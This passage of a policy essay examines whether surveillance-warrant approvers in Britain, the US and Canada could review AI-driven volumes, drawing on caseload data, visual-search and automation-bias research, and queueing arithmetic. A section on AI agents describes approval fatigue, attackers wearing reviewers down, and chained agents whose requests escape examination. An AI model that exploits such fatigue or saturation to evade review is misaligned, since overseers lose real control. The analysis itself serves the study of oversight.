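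Information regulators have had the surge in demand that the capacity argument predicts. Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report; new research into 'sharenting'* reports that Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, up 45 percent, and concluded 11,734, up 12 percent. Those percentages imply that the office concluded about 94 cases for every 100 it received in 2024, but only 73 in 2025. Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026) reports that Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has complained that it lacks the resources to meet "unprecedented" demand.

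Chatbots may well have contributed to the rise in Irish complaints, since they can turn a grievance into a formal complaint in a minute or so. But a count of complaints does not show who or what wrote them, and a large data breach or a change in public awareness could also produce a jump of this size. The Irish figures are better evidence that an office's output does not keep up with a sudden rise in its intake than that AI caused the rise.

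Patent offices look like a closer comparison, because inventors usually pay a professional to write their long, technical applications, and AI can make that much cheaper. But filings also depend on fees, subsidies and research budgets, so a rise since chatbots appeared would not prove that AI caused it. A stronger test would compare the change in filings among applicants who adopted AI drafting tools with the change among similar applicants who did not.

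A surge in warrant applications may not resemble a surge in complaints. Anyone can complain to a regulator, but only nine authorities can seek a British interception warrant, and a minister must decide on each one before it reaches a commissioner. Commissioners considered 3,059 targeted interception warrants in 2024, so ministers decided about 12 every working day. Ten times as many would mean about 120 decisions a day, and a hundred times as many would mean about 1,200, divided among a few ministers who also run departments.

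The ministers would therefore probably run out of time before the judges did. They might insist on reading everything, which would hold the volume down. They might also sign without reading, and the commissioner would then receive the whole surge without any real review by a minister. Ministers' time would limit police hacking warrants less, because law enforcement chiefs issue those and there are far more chiefs than ministers.

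### Actions that never reach a judge

The number of actions an AI system takes can change independently of the number of requests a judge receives. IPCO reports that British authorities issued 363,656 warrants and authorisations in 2024, and that only about 2 percent needed a Judicial Commissioner's approval. Some serious powers are outside the double lock of ministerial and judicial approval. That year, ministers alone authorised 436 interferences with property by the intelligence agencies and issued 92 authorisations for acts abroad.

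Suppose an AI system identifies 1,000 people who visit the terrorist website in the Code's example. If each person needed a separate warrant, reviewing the warrants at 65 minutes each would take one commissioner 144 working days, or 14 percent of all the commissioners' combined time in a year. If a thematic warrant already covers visitors to the site without naming them, the agency can add their phone numbers and email addresses itself, and the commissioners receive no new requests. But if the agency also wants those people's data from American companies under the UK-US agreement, a commissioner has to review each person the first time the agency targets them, so there would again be 1,000 reviews.

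The AI system does the same work in all three cases, so whether the commissioners have a thousand more decisions to consider or no more at all depends only on the law. A legal rule can add many decisions even if AI writes no extra warrants. The 3,265 reviews under the UK-US agreement increased the number of decisions commissioners had to consider by about 45 percent.

The capacity argument therefore holds only where the law requires a separate approval for each person or act. Where one approval covers many people, a large increase in AI-selected targets would not show up in the workload statistics. Agencies short of time would have a good reason to seek broader warrants, and overworked commissioners would have some reason to accept them. Judges might then spend more time on each request while knowing less about who is under surveillance.

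Canada's Intelligence Commissioner reviews authorisations that ministers give to the country's foreign signals agency and its security service. He received 14 in 2025, approving 13 and part of the other, according to The Canadian Press (2026). That is one every 26 days, so he could examine each very closely, and he says the agencies have made changes in response to his decisions. But a single authorisation can cover a whole programme of activity, and the security service's warrants against particular people go to the Federal Court instead. Britain's commissioners therefore don't have 500 times his workload, even though they handle about 500 times as many decisions.

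### Who limits the approvers' time

The 1,040 days that British commissioners provide equal the work of fewer than five full-time people, assuming 220 working days a year each. A government that wanted more review could pay for it, so the present limit is mostly a staffing decision.

Britain has added commissioners before. During the pandemic, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner appointed ten temporary Judicial Commissioners under emergency legislation, IPCO announced. Lady Dorrian and Lady Stacey were due to join through the slower ordinary process in May 2025, according to IPCO (2025).

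The time available to Britain's commissioners has recently fallen, however. Until October 2024 Britain had 15 commissioners who each gave 90 days, or 1,350 days in all. The change to 13 commissioners at 80 days each cut that total by 23 percent. On the 2024 workload, this reduced the most time a commissioner could spend on each request from 84 minutes to 65.

IPCO says it made the change after a review by a working group that included four commissioners, and that the change would not reduce the service for authorisations. That is believable for warrants, since their numbers had been steady. If commissioners had spare days, there was a case for not paying for them. But spare days also let an approving body absorb a sudden rise in requests, and IPCO made the cut in the year it began preparing for agencies' use of AI.

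IPCO lists eight responsibilities it has taken on since 2017 without extra money, including oversight of the UK-US agreement. Applications to keep an undercover officer deployed for more than a year rose from about six a month in 2023 to more than ten in 2024. For each one, IPCO has to inspect the operation, write a report and get a commissioner's approval.

IPCO spent £15.3 million of its £15.9 million budget in 2024/25. Its allocation for the next year was £15.31 million, and its pay budget had not risen since 2017, even though salaries had. The smaller allocation also delayed improvements to the IT system that handles warrants, which IPCO had hoped would save staff time. IPCO told the government that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower decisions on communications data.

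Even with more money, the supply of commissioners would be limited, because the law requires them to have held high judicial office. To keep 65 minutes for each request at ten times the volume, Britain would need 130 commissioners working 80 days each, and the High Court of England and Wales has only around a hundred judges. Retired judges and longer hours would help, but a hundred times the volume would require 1,300 commissioners, far more than there are senior judges to fill the posts.

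### Officials who decide at volume

An independent office in Britain already decides hundreds of thousands of requests for communications data a year, and judges make almost none of the decisions. Police forces and other authorities used to approve most of these requests themselves. A change in the law to comply with EU rules led to the separate Office for Communications Data Authorisations, which began work in March 2019 and merged into the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) in 2024.

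The Investigatory Powers Commissioner is legally responsible for these decisions but delegates them to trained officials, as IPCO's *Authorisations* explains. At first, the office had just over 100 staff in Manchester and Birmingham and opened from 7am to 10pm every day, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. The staff were civil servants, some of them graduates in their first job and others recruited from private companies, government departments or law enforcement.

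An applicant sends a request through a case management system, and an official decides whether it is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The official can authorise it, reject it or return it for rework. IPCO says officials reject a request only if they think it flawed enough to be unlawful, and return most of the others that they won't authorise. They might ask exactly which data the applicant wants, or why the intrusion is justified.

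In 2024 the officials made 320,539 decisions, according to IPCO. They authorised 291,345 requests, returned 29,129 (about 9 percent) and rejected 65. British authorities reported 345,567 communications data authorisations that year, which is higher because it includes urgent and national security cases that did not go through the office.

The reasons for returning requests suggest that the officials examine the substance of a request as well as its form. Lack of necessity was the most common, at 18 percent of the reasons, and proportionality came next at 12 percent. Wrong or unclear dates and times made up another 10 percent. Catching a wrong date can prevent an injustice, since a mistake in a time or a digit can send the police to the wrong person's home. Several of the errors IPCO investigated in 2024 were of that kind.

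Less time is available for each request than for each warrant, though not absurdly little. OCDA still had around 100 staff in October 2023, according to IPCO's *OCDA assesses one million applications* (2023). If all of them decided requests full-time, the 2024 workload would leave about 31 minutes for each request, or about 19 if only 60 did. Each decision also costs little. IPCO's entire spending in 2024/25, which also paid for the inspectors and the judges, came to less than £48 per decision.

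Between 2020 and 2023 the office's decisions grew by a third, while its staff stayed at about 100. Assuming again that everyone on staff decides requests, the time for each fell from about 44 minutes to 33. The share of requests that officials returned also fell, from 10.6 percent to 7.7 percent, then rose to 9.1 percent in 2024.

Under the capacity argument, the return rate fell because hurried officials caught less. IPCO thinks that applications have generally improved, and that the rise in 2024 came partly from more complex requests and a wider definition of communications data. It calls the number of returns in 2024 "an illustration of the level of scrutiny". But if a high number of returns is evidence of scrutiny, a falling rate should be some evidence of less scrutiny. Neither a return rate nor a refusal rate can show whether applications got better or checking got weaker. The later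 recovery, under a still heavier load, is at least some evidence against a simple decline in scrutiny.

It is less clear how the office would cope with a sudden jump in requests. Before the office opened, the Home Office used past inspections to forecast how many requests it would get, and by the end of the first phase the total was 97 percent of the forecast. London's Metropolitan Police sent 124 percent of what the planners expected, and IPCO says the office handled the excess without loss of service. But a quarter more requests than expected from one police force is a modest increase, and planners forecasting the output of new AI systems would have no past inspections to work from.

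Judged by workload alone, officials could also take over much of the warrant work. At 65 minutes a request and 220 working days a year, 47 full-time officials could handle ten times today's warrants, and 473 could handle a hundred times. IPCO's pay bill was about £11 million in 2024/25. According to IPCO, the judges' side of the organisation employed about 50 people before the merger. Adding the data office's 100 gives an average pay cost of very roughly £73,000 a head. At that rate, 473 officials would cost about £35 million a year, which is more than double IPCO's budget but small compared with what agencies would be spending on the surveillance itself. Parliament would have to change the law first, because the 2016 Act gives the decision on warrants to Judicial Commissioners.

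Officials would lack the standing of retired judges. A retired judge has no promotion to seek and has decades of experience ruling against governments. An official has a manager and a target for turnaround times, and may have come from a police force or hope to join one. New officials in IPCO's authorisations team get a six-week induction, which may be enough to assess a request to identify the owner of a phone number but would not prepare many people to overrule a Home Secretary.

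A dispute over communications data shows what a judge can add. MI5 and GCHQ had been inviting companies to hand over such data voluntarily. Under the official code, authorities were not to invite telecoms operators to do this by relying on exemptions from data protection law. The agencies argued that they needed no exemption, because the companies' customers could learn from published statutes that such disclosures were possible. Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and a former senior appeal judge, found it "wholly unrealistic" to expect customers to know complex legislation and ruled that both agencies had made an error. An official might well have spotted the same weakness, but would have found it much harder to make the agencies accept the answer. Even Leveson's ruling had a limited effect, because he accepted that strict obedience to the rule would be unworkable, and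 the government removed it from the code in 2025.

British law requires a Judicial Commissioner's approval for one especially sensitive kind of data request, where an authority wants communications data to identify a journalist's source. In a 2024 case, an anonymous caller had told a journalist where to find an explosive device, and investigators wanted the journalist's incoming call records. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office had to decide whether the caller was a legally protected source or a criminal using the journalist to pass on a warning. It treated the caller as a source, and a commissioner approved the request. The request would have looked much like any other among that year's 329,098 applications, so the safeguard depended on someone noticing that the phone belonged to a journalist before the request went through as routine.

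## How human reviewers perform under heavy load

People who review long runs of similar cases are often bad at noticing an exception such as the journalist's phone, and giving them more time only partly helps. Research from hospitals, airports, courts and software suggests that review gets worse under load in at least four ways, which have different remedies.

The simplest problem is a lack of time. A hurried reviewer reads less of each file and relies on things that are quick to check, such as whether every section contains some text or whether the applicant is usually reliable. The Utah judges who took a median of three minutes per warrant probably did some of this. Hiring more reviewers would fix the lack of time.

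Even reviewers with plenty of time can be affected by automation bias, in which they rely on a machine's output instead of looking further themselves. Psychologists distinguish omission errors, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alert, from commission errors, where someone follows the system's bad advice despite evidence against it. A commissioner risks an omission error if they don't check for legally privileged material because the system didn't flag any.

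Habituation means that a person's response to a prompt weakens as the prompt is repeated. A user thinks about the first permission request from a system. After two hundred requests with no bad result, the user clicks "approve" by reflex, much as people accept cookies on a website.

The last of the four problems arises when reviewers hardly ever find anything wrong. They start to expect nothing, stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before calling something a problem. This can happen even without a machine or a deadline, and it has been studied in more experiments than any of the other three.

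### Missing what is rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to find target objects in cluttered pictures, somewhat like the X-ray images that airport screeners see. People could look at each picture for as long as they wanted. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses were mistaken key presses. Their 20 participants each searched 1,400 pictures for tools among blurred photographs of other objects. The researchers warned them that tools would be rare and told them not to answer "absent" automatically. Half the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. In that group the effect of rarity largely disappeared, which suggests that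 people had often seen the tool just after answering. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained missed tumours, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while the participants spent under three on each picture.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. About 0.3 percent of the patients screened there had cancer, and the added cases raised the share only to about 1 percent. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed far fewer cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

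| Task | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in baggage-like pictures, Wolfe's 2005 experiment | 7% (in half the pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Tools among photographs, Fleck and Mitroff | 10% (in half) | 31% (in 2%) |
| The same, with a key to correct the last answer | 4% (in half) | 10% (in 2%) |
| Cancers in mammograms, Evans and colleagues | 12% (in half) | 30% (in about 1%) |

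The radiologists knew that the second session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But one would expect people to try harder when they believe the patients are real, and the radiologists did worse in that setting.

Some targets are much rarer than those in the table. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

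Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how searchers change when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity (how well someone can tell a target from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before answering "present"). Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it raised the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Professionals were not reliably more resistant than novices. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, so the true figure may be lower.

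These reviewers could still recognise a target, but they needed more evidence to decide that they were looking at one. Some may also have stopped paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting thoughts.

### Whether judges would miss them too

Judges are looking for rare targets. The British refusal rate is close to the frequency of the rarest items in the baggage game, and counting queries as well as refusals raises it to 1.5 percent at most. Approving is also easier than refusing, because a refusal needs written reasons.

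However, a commissioner has up to an hour for each request at today's volume, and nobody signs a warrant by a slip of the hand. The task also differs, because a screener looks for an object with a more or less familiar shape, while the flaw in an application may be an omission, such as a failure to consider a less intrusive method.

An experiment closer to a judge's work produced the opposite result. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and reviewed proposals for scientific studies. As the researchers made unethical proposals rarer, participants began to object to innocuous ones, the Harvard Gazette (2018) reported. *Prevalence-induced concept change* (2018), the paper that describes the experiment, found the same pattern with threatening faces and coloured dots. The pattern persisted even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it. If judges behave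 the same way, they would become stricter as bad requests became rarer.

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference. According to Caruso and colleagues, people who sort ambiguous cases without being told whether they were right tend to broaden their definition of a problem. Those who are told after each case learn that problems are rare, so they need more evidence to call something a problem. In visual search, feedback after every picture considerably increased the shift toward answering "absent".

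Judges rarely get feedback on covert surveillance, which on this evidence gives them some protection against overlooking rare bad requests. That protection may be weak, because Fleck and Mitroff's participants got no feedback and still missed 31 percent of the rare tools. Judges can also learn that bad requests are scarce in other ways, including from their own office's annual report. They refuse so few requests that they show no sign of seeing problems everywhere.

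Better drafting by AI could make defective requests rarer and cause reviewers to miss more of them. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 requests, 50 of them defective, and the judge misses 12 percent of the defects, or six. AI drafting then cuts the share of defective requests to a tenth and raises the volume tenfold. The judge still faces 50 defects, but now among 10,000 requests. At the 30 percent miss rate from the mammography clinic, 15 defective requests would take effect, more than twice as many as before, even though the average request would be much better.

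### Green's case against human oversight

Many governments have responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, bills and guidance documents and argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies require.

Twenty of the 41 policies Green reviewed restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green thinks these restrictions are the easiest to get around, since an agency can add a person who signs whatever the system recommends. Other policies call for the person to use discretion and override the algorithm when it is wrong, but people are bad at recognizing when it is wrong. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override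 risk scores to detain defendants whose risk scores favored release, and their overrides are often harsher when the defendant is Black.

The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the person understands the system and weighs all the relevant factors, but Green found that none of them defined the term. He also cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. In others, training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

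His second complaint is that oversight rules make bad systems look safe and shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a faulty facial recognition match, the officers were blamed by both the companies behind the software and the police chief, whose department had chosen to use it.

Most of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a face matches or whether a defendant will reoffend. A commissioner reviewing proportionality makes a legal judgment, which can't be scored for accuracy in the same way. Green would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly or wholly to humans. His evidence applies much more directly to the facts in the file, such as a model's conclusion that a certain phone belongs to a certain suspect. He also reports an exception, in which staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their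 algorithm's errors.

Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show through experiments that the people meant to oversee it can do so. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it was approved. Some uses would be banned however good the oversight. For surveillance, this would check the target-selection system itself as well as the warrants it generates. Public review would be difficult, however, because surveillance is secret. A court or commissioner could examine the agency's evidence in private, but that would lose the democratic review that Green considers essential.

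In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these methods, so the results don't show that the preferred ones catch more errors.

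*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that people trusted an AI system too little. The second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. In 13 of those cases, the AI had correctly flagged the cancer and the human dismissed the flag. In the other 32, the first reader had also missed the cancer. A second check adds little when both checkers overlook the same things, which is a reason to worry about a minister and a commissioner who read the same file.

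### An appeals board that sped up

The US Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, hears appeals of immigration judges' decisions, often about whether someone must leave the country. The board publicly cut the work it did on each case, and laboratory studies can't show what happens when a whole institution does that.

The Board of Immigration Appeals' caseload nearly doubled, from 14,233 appeals in fiscal year 1994 to 28,146 in 1998, according to the Department of Justice (1999). A new rule then let one member, instead of the usual panel of three, uphold a decision without writing an opinion if the result was correct and any errors were harmless. The Department of Justice's *Board of Immigration Appeals* (2002) later sent many more cases to single members to reduce delays and clear the backlog. Attorney General John Ashcroft also cut the board from 23 members to 11.

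The backlog fell from 56,000 cases in August 2002 to about 28,000 in January 2006, while more than 40,000 new appeals and other matters arrived each year. The board must therefore have been finishing about 48,000 a year, or roughly 20 per working day for each of its 11 members.

Petitions to the federal courts of appeals against the board's decisions rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2001 to about 12,000 in 2005. The board was issuing more decisions, but only perhaps twice as many, so a much larger share of the people who lost must have petitioned.

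The Department of Justice defended the changes in a 2006 fact sheet, saying that each case got the time it needed and that federal courts still upheld more than 90 percent of the board's decisions, about the same as before. That is evidence against a collapse in quality. But with six times as many petitions and a steady rate, courts overturned or sent back about six times as many decisions. If the extra petitions came from people with weaker cases, one might also expect the success rate to have fallen. That it didn't could mean that the board's decisions had got worse, or that many people with good cases had never reached a court before.

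Other changes make the cause hard to isolate. The board was clearing old cases at the same time, and a petition may have become a more attractive way to delay removal once the board no longer took years to decide cases. A former member said Ashcroft had removed the liberals. If so, outcomes could have changed because of who remained rather than how fast they worked.

Regulations also fixed the wording of the short orders, so an order that followed two hours of study looked the same as one that followed two minutes. In the case of a refugee named Smriko, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a board member had acted arbitrarily by upholding a decision without an opinion, because the case raised a legal question the board should have answered. Smriko had a lawyer, a decision to challenge and a court to take it to, but the target of a secret warrant usually has none of these.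 The quality of an approving body's reviews could therefore decline in a similar way for years without a surge in appeals to reveal it.

### Approving the work of many agents

Habituation has become a practical problem for people who use AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who must pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. They approve prompt after prompt to keep it working and stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

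*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity have each identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Both companies sell agents and have little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem, which makes their admission somewhat more credible. Google DeepMind researchers also expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue by wearing reviewers down with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

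A judge has less incentive to approve than these users do. The users want their task finished, and each prompt gets in the way. A judge gains nothing from the surveillance going ahead, although one with 200 files waiting does benefit from finishing the current one.

With many agents, the number of prompts is not the only difficulty. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. Oversight saturates when the agents produce more activity than their overseers can follow. The system's behaviour also depends on how the agents interact, and their messages to each other may become hard for people to read.

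One AI agent might flag a phone number as suspicious, a second might cite the flag in a request for call records, and a third might use those records to justify hacking the phone. Each request might look sound to the judge who receives it, even though both depend on the original flag, which no one has examined since it was raised. More judges would not necessarily help, because each would still see only one step. Reid and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about such failures but don't measure how often they happen.

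Companies have responded by asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. Users can review an agent's plan before it starts, change a proposed action, or have the agent stop before it does anything irreversible. This reduces habituation, but more individual steps go unexamined.

### Losing the skill to review

People who only check work may slowly lose the ability to do it. Green draws on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation removes the practice people need to maintain a skill, but leaves them with the hardest part of the job, which is spotting when the machine has failed.

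Some evidence from medicine suggests that people may lose skill after working with AI. At four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of unaided colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI detection aid, and in 22 percent of unaided ones afterwards, according to a 2025 study in a Lancet journal. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill could explain part of the drop.

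Senior judges may be slow to lose a skill they spent decades acquiring in contested hearings, but agency officials seem more at risk. Officials learn where the awkward facts tend to be by writing dozens of applications, and a successor who has only approved machine-written drafts may not know. Judges depend on these officials to catch problems first, and would probably not notice for some time if the officials stopped doing so.

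### When reviewers do catch errors

Telling people to be careful does little to stop them missing rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff's participants had warnings and a prompt to rest after every 200 pictures, but they still missed rare tools. People also still miss rare targets more often than common ones when forced to wait before answering, which suggests that extra time alone won't solve the problem.

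*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 raised detection of rare targets. They interrupted the search with bursts of pictures in which targets were common and gave feedback during the bursts, but this also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead spread the extra targets through the whole task, and found that this worked equally well without increasing false alarms. The benefit came mostly from making targets seem more common, and was strongest for the kind of target the researchers had added.

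Airports already do something similar with software that projects fake weapons into images of real bags, tells screeners at once when they have spotted one, and records their scores. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low must retrain. Planted warrant requests might therefore help judges catch more defects, as well as measure how many they catch. But a judge who keeps seeing planted requests with wrong phone numbers would probably get better at finding those and not much better at noticing a weak argument that the warrant is proportionate. The organiser would therefore have to keep changing the defects. Inserted tests may also be no better than a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

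Accountability helps only if it covers the right mistakes. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override its algorithm, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. Refusing a warrant also takes British commissioners more work than approving one, though the difference is smaller. Asking them for a specific reason with each approval would make the work more equal, provided the reasons did not turn into standard text like the immigration board's orders.

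There is less evidence that rotation helps. If wandering attention causes most misses, shorter sessions and a change of task should help, and the FISC's week-long turns may already do so. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation also matters, which is a reason to give judges varied cases rather than a day of near-identical ones.

Green points to a more promising way to reduce automation bias, which is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. A judge could read the evidence before reading the AI-written argument. This takes longer, and it works only if the judge has access to the evidence. A reviewer who learns about a case only from the system under review has nothing to check it against, however alert they are.

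## Actions that cannot wait for an approver

A judge who reads the evidence before the agency's argument needs at least several minutes, even when no other cases are waiting. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, who received 14 authorisations in 2025, is far from overloaded, but he still could not review an agency's response to a network attack if it had to act within a minute. Speed and volume are therefore separate problems. Hiring more judges helps an approving body handle more cases, but does little to speed up the review of a single file.

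The two problems interact, because an approving body slows down as it gets busier, well before it runs out of capacity.

### How waiting times grow

Suppose an approving body can decide eight requests a day on average, or about one an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time between a request's arrival and the decision is

*average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)*

where both rates are in requests per day.

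| Requests arriving per day | Share of capacity | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | a quarter of a day |
| 6 | 75% | half a day |
| 7 | 88% | 1 day |
| 7.5 | 94% | 2 days |
| 7.9 | 99% | 10 days |
| 8 or more | 100% or more | no stable average, because the backlog keeps growing |

Going from 7 requests a day to 7.9 adds 13 percent to the work but makes the wait ten times as long. This happens because approvers can't save unused time for later. If no requests arrive on Tuesday morning, that capacity is lost, and when five arrive together on Wednesday they have to queue. A body with plenty of spare capacity clears the queue by the evening, but one working at 99 percent of capacity has almost no time left for it. At nine requests a day, the backlog grows by one every day. After a working year of 220 days, it would reach 220 requests, which is more than five weeks' work.

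The formula assumes that one reviewer takes requests in order, that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly an hour, the average at 7.9 arrivals would be about five days instead of ten. The averages are also long-run figures, so a body that started with no backlog could take years to reach the ten-day average.

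AI would most obviously break the assumption that requests arrive independently of each other. A system that maps a smuggling network might file 50 requests in the same minute. If each took an hour to review, the body in the example would need more than six days to clear them, even if it had been idle the week before. So even if calculations like those done earlier for Britain and the United States show that an approving body has enough hours for a year's requests, it can still be days late with many of them.

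### Acting first and asking afterwards

British and American law both let officials start surveillance without a judge's approval when waiting would defeat the purpose.

In Britain, the *Interception of communications code of practice* treats a case as urgent if it would not be reasonably practicable to get a commissioner's approval in the time available. The case should involve an imminent threat to life or serious harm, such as a kidnapping, or an opportunity that will soon pass. The Code gives the example of a suspected arms dealer who books a last-minute trip to Britain, arriving in 24 hours and staying for two days. In urgent cases, interception can begin once the minister issues the warrant, or a senior official signs it after briefing the minister.

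Whoever issued the warrant must then tell a Judicial Commissioner. Under section 24 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the commissioner must approve or refuse it by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. The deadline for a warrant issued on a Friday is the following Wednesday, and for one issued on Christmas Eve 2026 it is New Year's Eve. An urgent warrant expires after five working days unless the minister renews it, and a renewed one lasts six months.

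Urgent warrants, which take effect before a judge has reviewed them, are common. According to IPCO, 264 of the 3,058 targeted interception warrants in 2024 were urgent (about 9 percent), as were 565 of the 3,028 targeted equipment interference warrants (about 19 percent). For the two kinds combined, the share was about one in seven. Equipment interference, or hacking, may be urgent more often because a device is sometimes reachable only for a short time. Whether agencies label too many cases urgent is a question of triage.

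The American procedure relies more on one official. The Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance after reasonably determining that an emergency exists and that the facts would support an order, according to the statutory text that CustomsMobile reproduces. The Attorney General or a designee must tell a FISC judge at the time of the authorisation. The government must then apply to the court, and the surveillance must stop after seven days if the court has not approved it.

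Congress has lengthened this period twice. The amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Issuance of order* shows that the government had 24 hours to apply until 2001 and then 72 hours until 2008. A longer period gives lawyers time to write a proper application. If AI could draft that application in twenty minutes, there would be less reason to allow a week, although someone would still have to check the facts.

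Ordinary American requests move more slowly. The government must normally give the court seven days' notice of a proposed application, though this rule does not apply to emergencies and the court can waive it in other cases. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate in a letter that novel or complex matters sometimes take longer. The law gives judges more time when one decision covers more people, as with the yearly section 702 certifications. The court has 30 days to rule on these, and the government typically sent a draft about a month before filing the final version.

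Both countries define an emergency partly by how long approval takes. The British test is whether a commissioner could practicably decide in time, and the American test is whether the government could obtain an order with due diligence before it needs to act. A slower approving body therefore makes more cases urgent. If commissioners normally answer within two hours, the arms dealer's visit can go through the ordinary double lock. If they take ten days, it can't, and neither can any other opportunity that will pass within ten days. Urgent reviews also have a statutory deadline, so commissioners would presumably do them first, which would delay other cases and push still more of them onto the urgent route. An overloaded approving body could lose much of its power to approve in advance without any change to the Act.

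British law has one faster route, which is to approve a warrant's scope first and let the agency fill in details. If the company in the sanctions case creates new email addresses, a senior person in the agency can add them without asking a minister or a judge. Adding a person to a thematic warrant that names its subjects requires a minister or a senior official acting for one, who normally has to notify a commissioner afterwards. Police forces need a commissioner's approval first, or afterwards if the change is urgent, according to IPCO's *Useful Definitions*.

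All of these procedures still require a person to act first. An Attorney General cannot make two determinations and call a judge in the second or so that Rozenshtein's imaginary cyber agent took to choose a counterattack. For actions at that speed, the only possible prior approval is a general one that covers the system and the conditions under which it may act.

### What a refusal can undo

When a British commissioner refuses to approve an urgent warrant, the warrant lapses. The minister cannot renew it, or ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to overturn the refusal as they could with an ordinary warrant. Section 25 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the agency to stop as soon as reasonably practicable. The commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected or limit how it uses the material, after considering any representations from the minister and the agency.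 The target has no right to make representations and will not know about the warrant.

Stopping a hacking operation may require more hacking, for example to remove software the agency planted. Section 110 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* therefore lets the commissioner authorise further interference for that purpose. Under both sections, whatever the agency did before the refusal remains lawful, so an official has little to fear from wrongly expecting the commissioner to approve.

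The American rule is stricter on the government. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 50—War and National Defense*, if the court does not approve the surveillance, the government generally cannot use the information in legal proceedings or share it. The Attorney General can make an exception for information that shows a threat of death or serious bodily harm.

British commissioners refused nine interception and equipment interference warrants of all kinds in 2024. Even if all nine had been urgent, the commissioners would have refused only about 1 percent of the urgent warrants put to them. That figure has the same weakness as every other refusal rate, but it does mean that commissioners rarely use their power to order destruction.

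Deletion also does not fully undo an interception. Analysts still know what they have read, and a deletion order reaches only the copies that the agency can find. Martin reported in October 2026 that GCHQ cannot account for thousands of portable storage devices, some of which may hold data obtained under the Act. AI makes the problem worse. A gap of three working days before review was tolerable when analysts needed most of that time to translate the calls, but an AI system could use the material the same day. Suppose an agency intercepts a phone on Friday under an urgent warrant, and by that evening an AI system has used the messages to propose 30 more targets. On Wednesday the commissioner refuses the warrant and orders the agency to destroy the messages. The Act refers to "material obtained under the warrant", which does not obviously cover a list of names that a system inferred from that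 material.

Urgency can also weaken the review itself. Aldin (2020) summarises a 2015 case in which the FISC had to rule after an emergency authorisation for a pen register, which records the numbers a phone dials. The seven-day limit also covers these devices (GovInfo). The judge, James Boasberg, considered appointing an outside lawyer to argue the other side, but concluded that the two days he had were too few to appoint someone and get a meaningful brief. He therefore reviewed the request without hearing an opposing argument.

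### When prior approval is worth the wait

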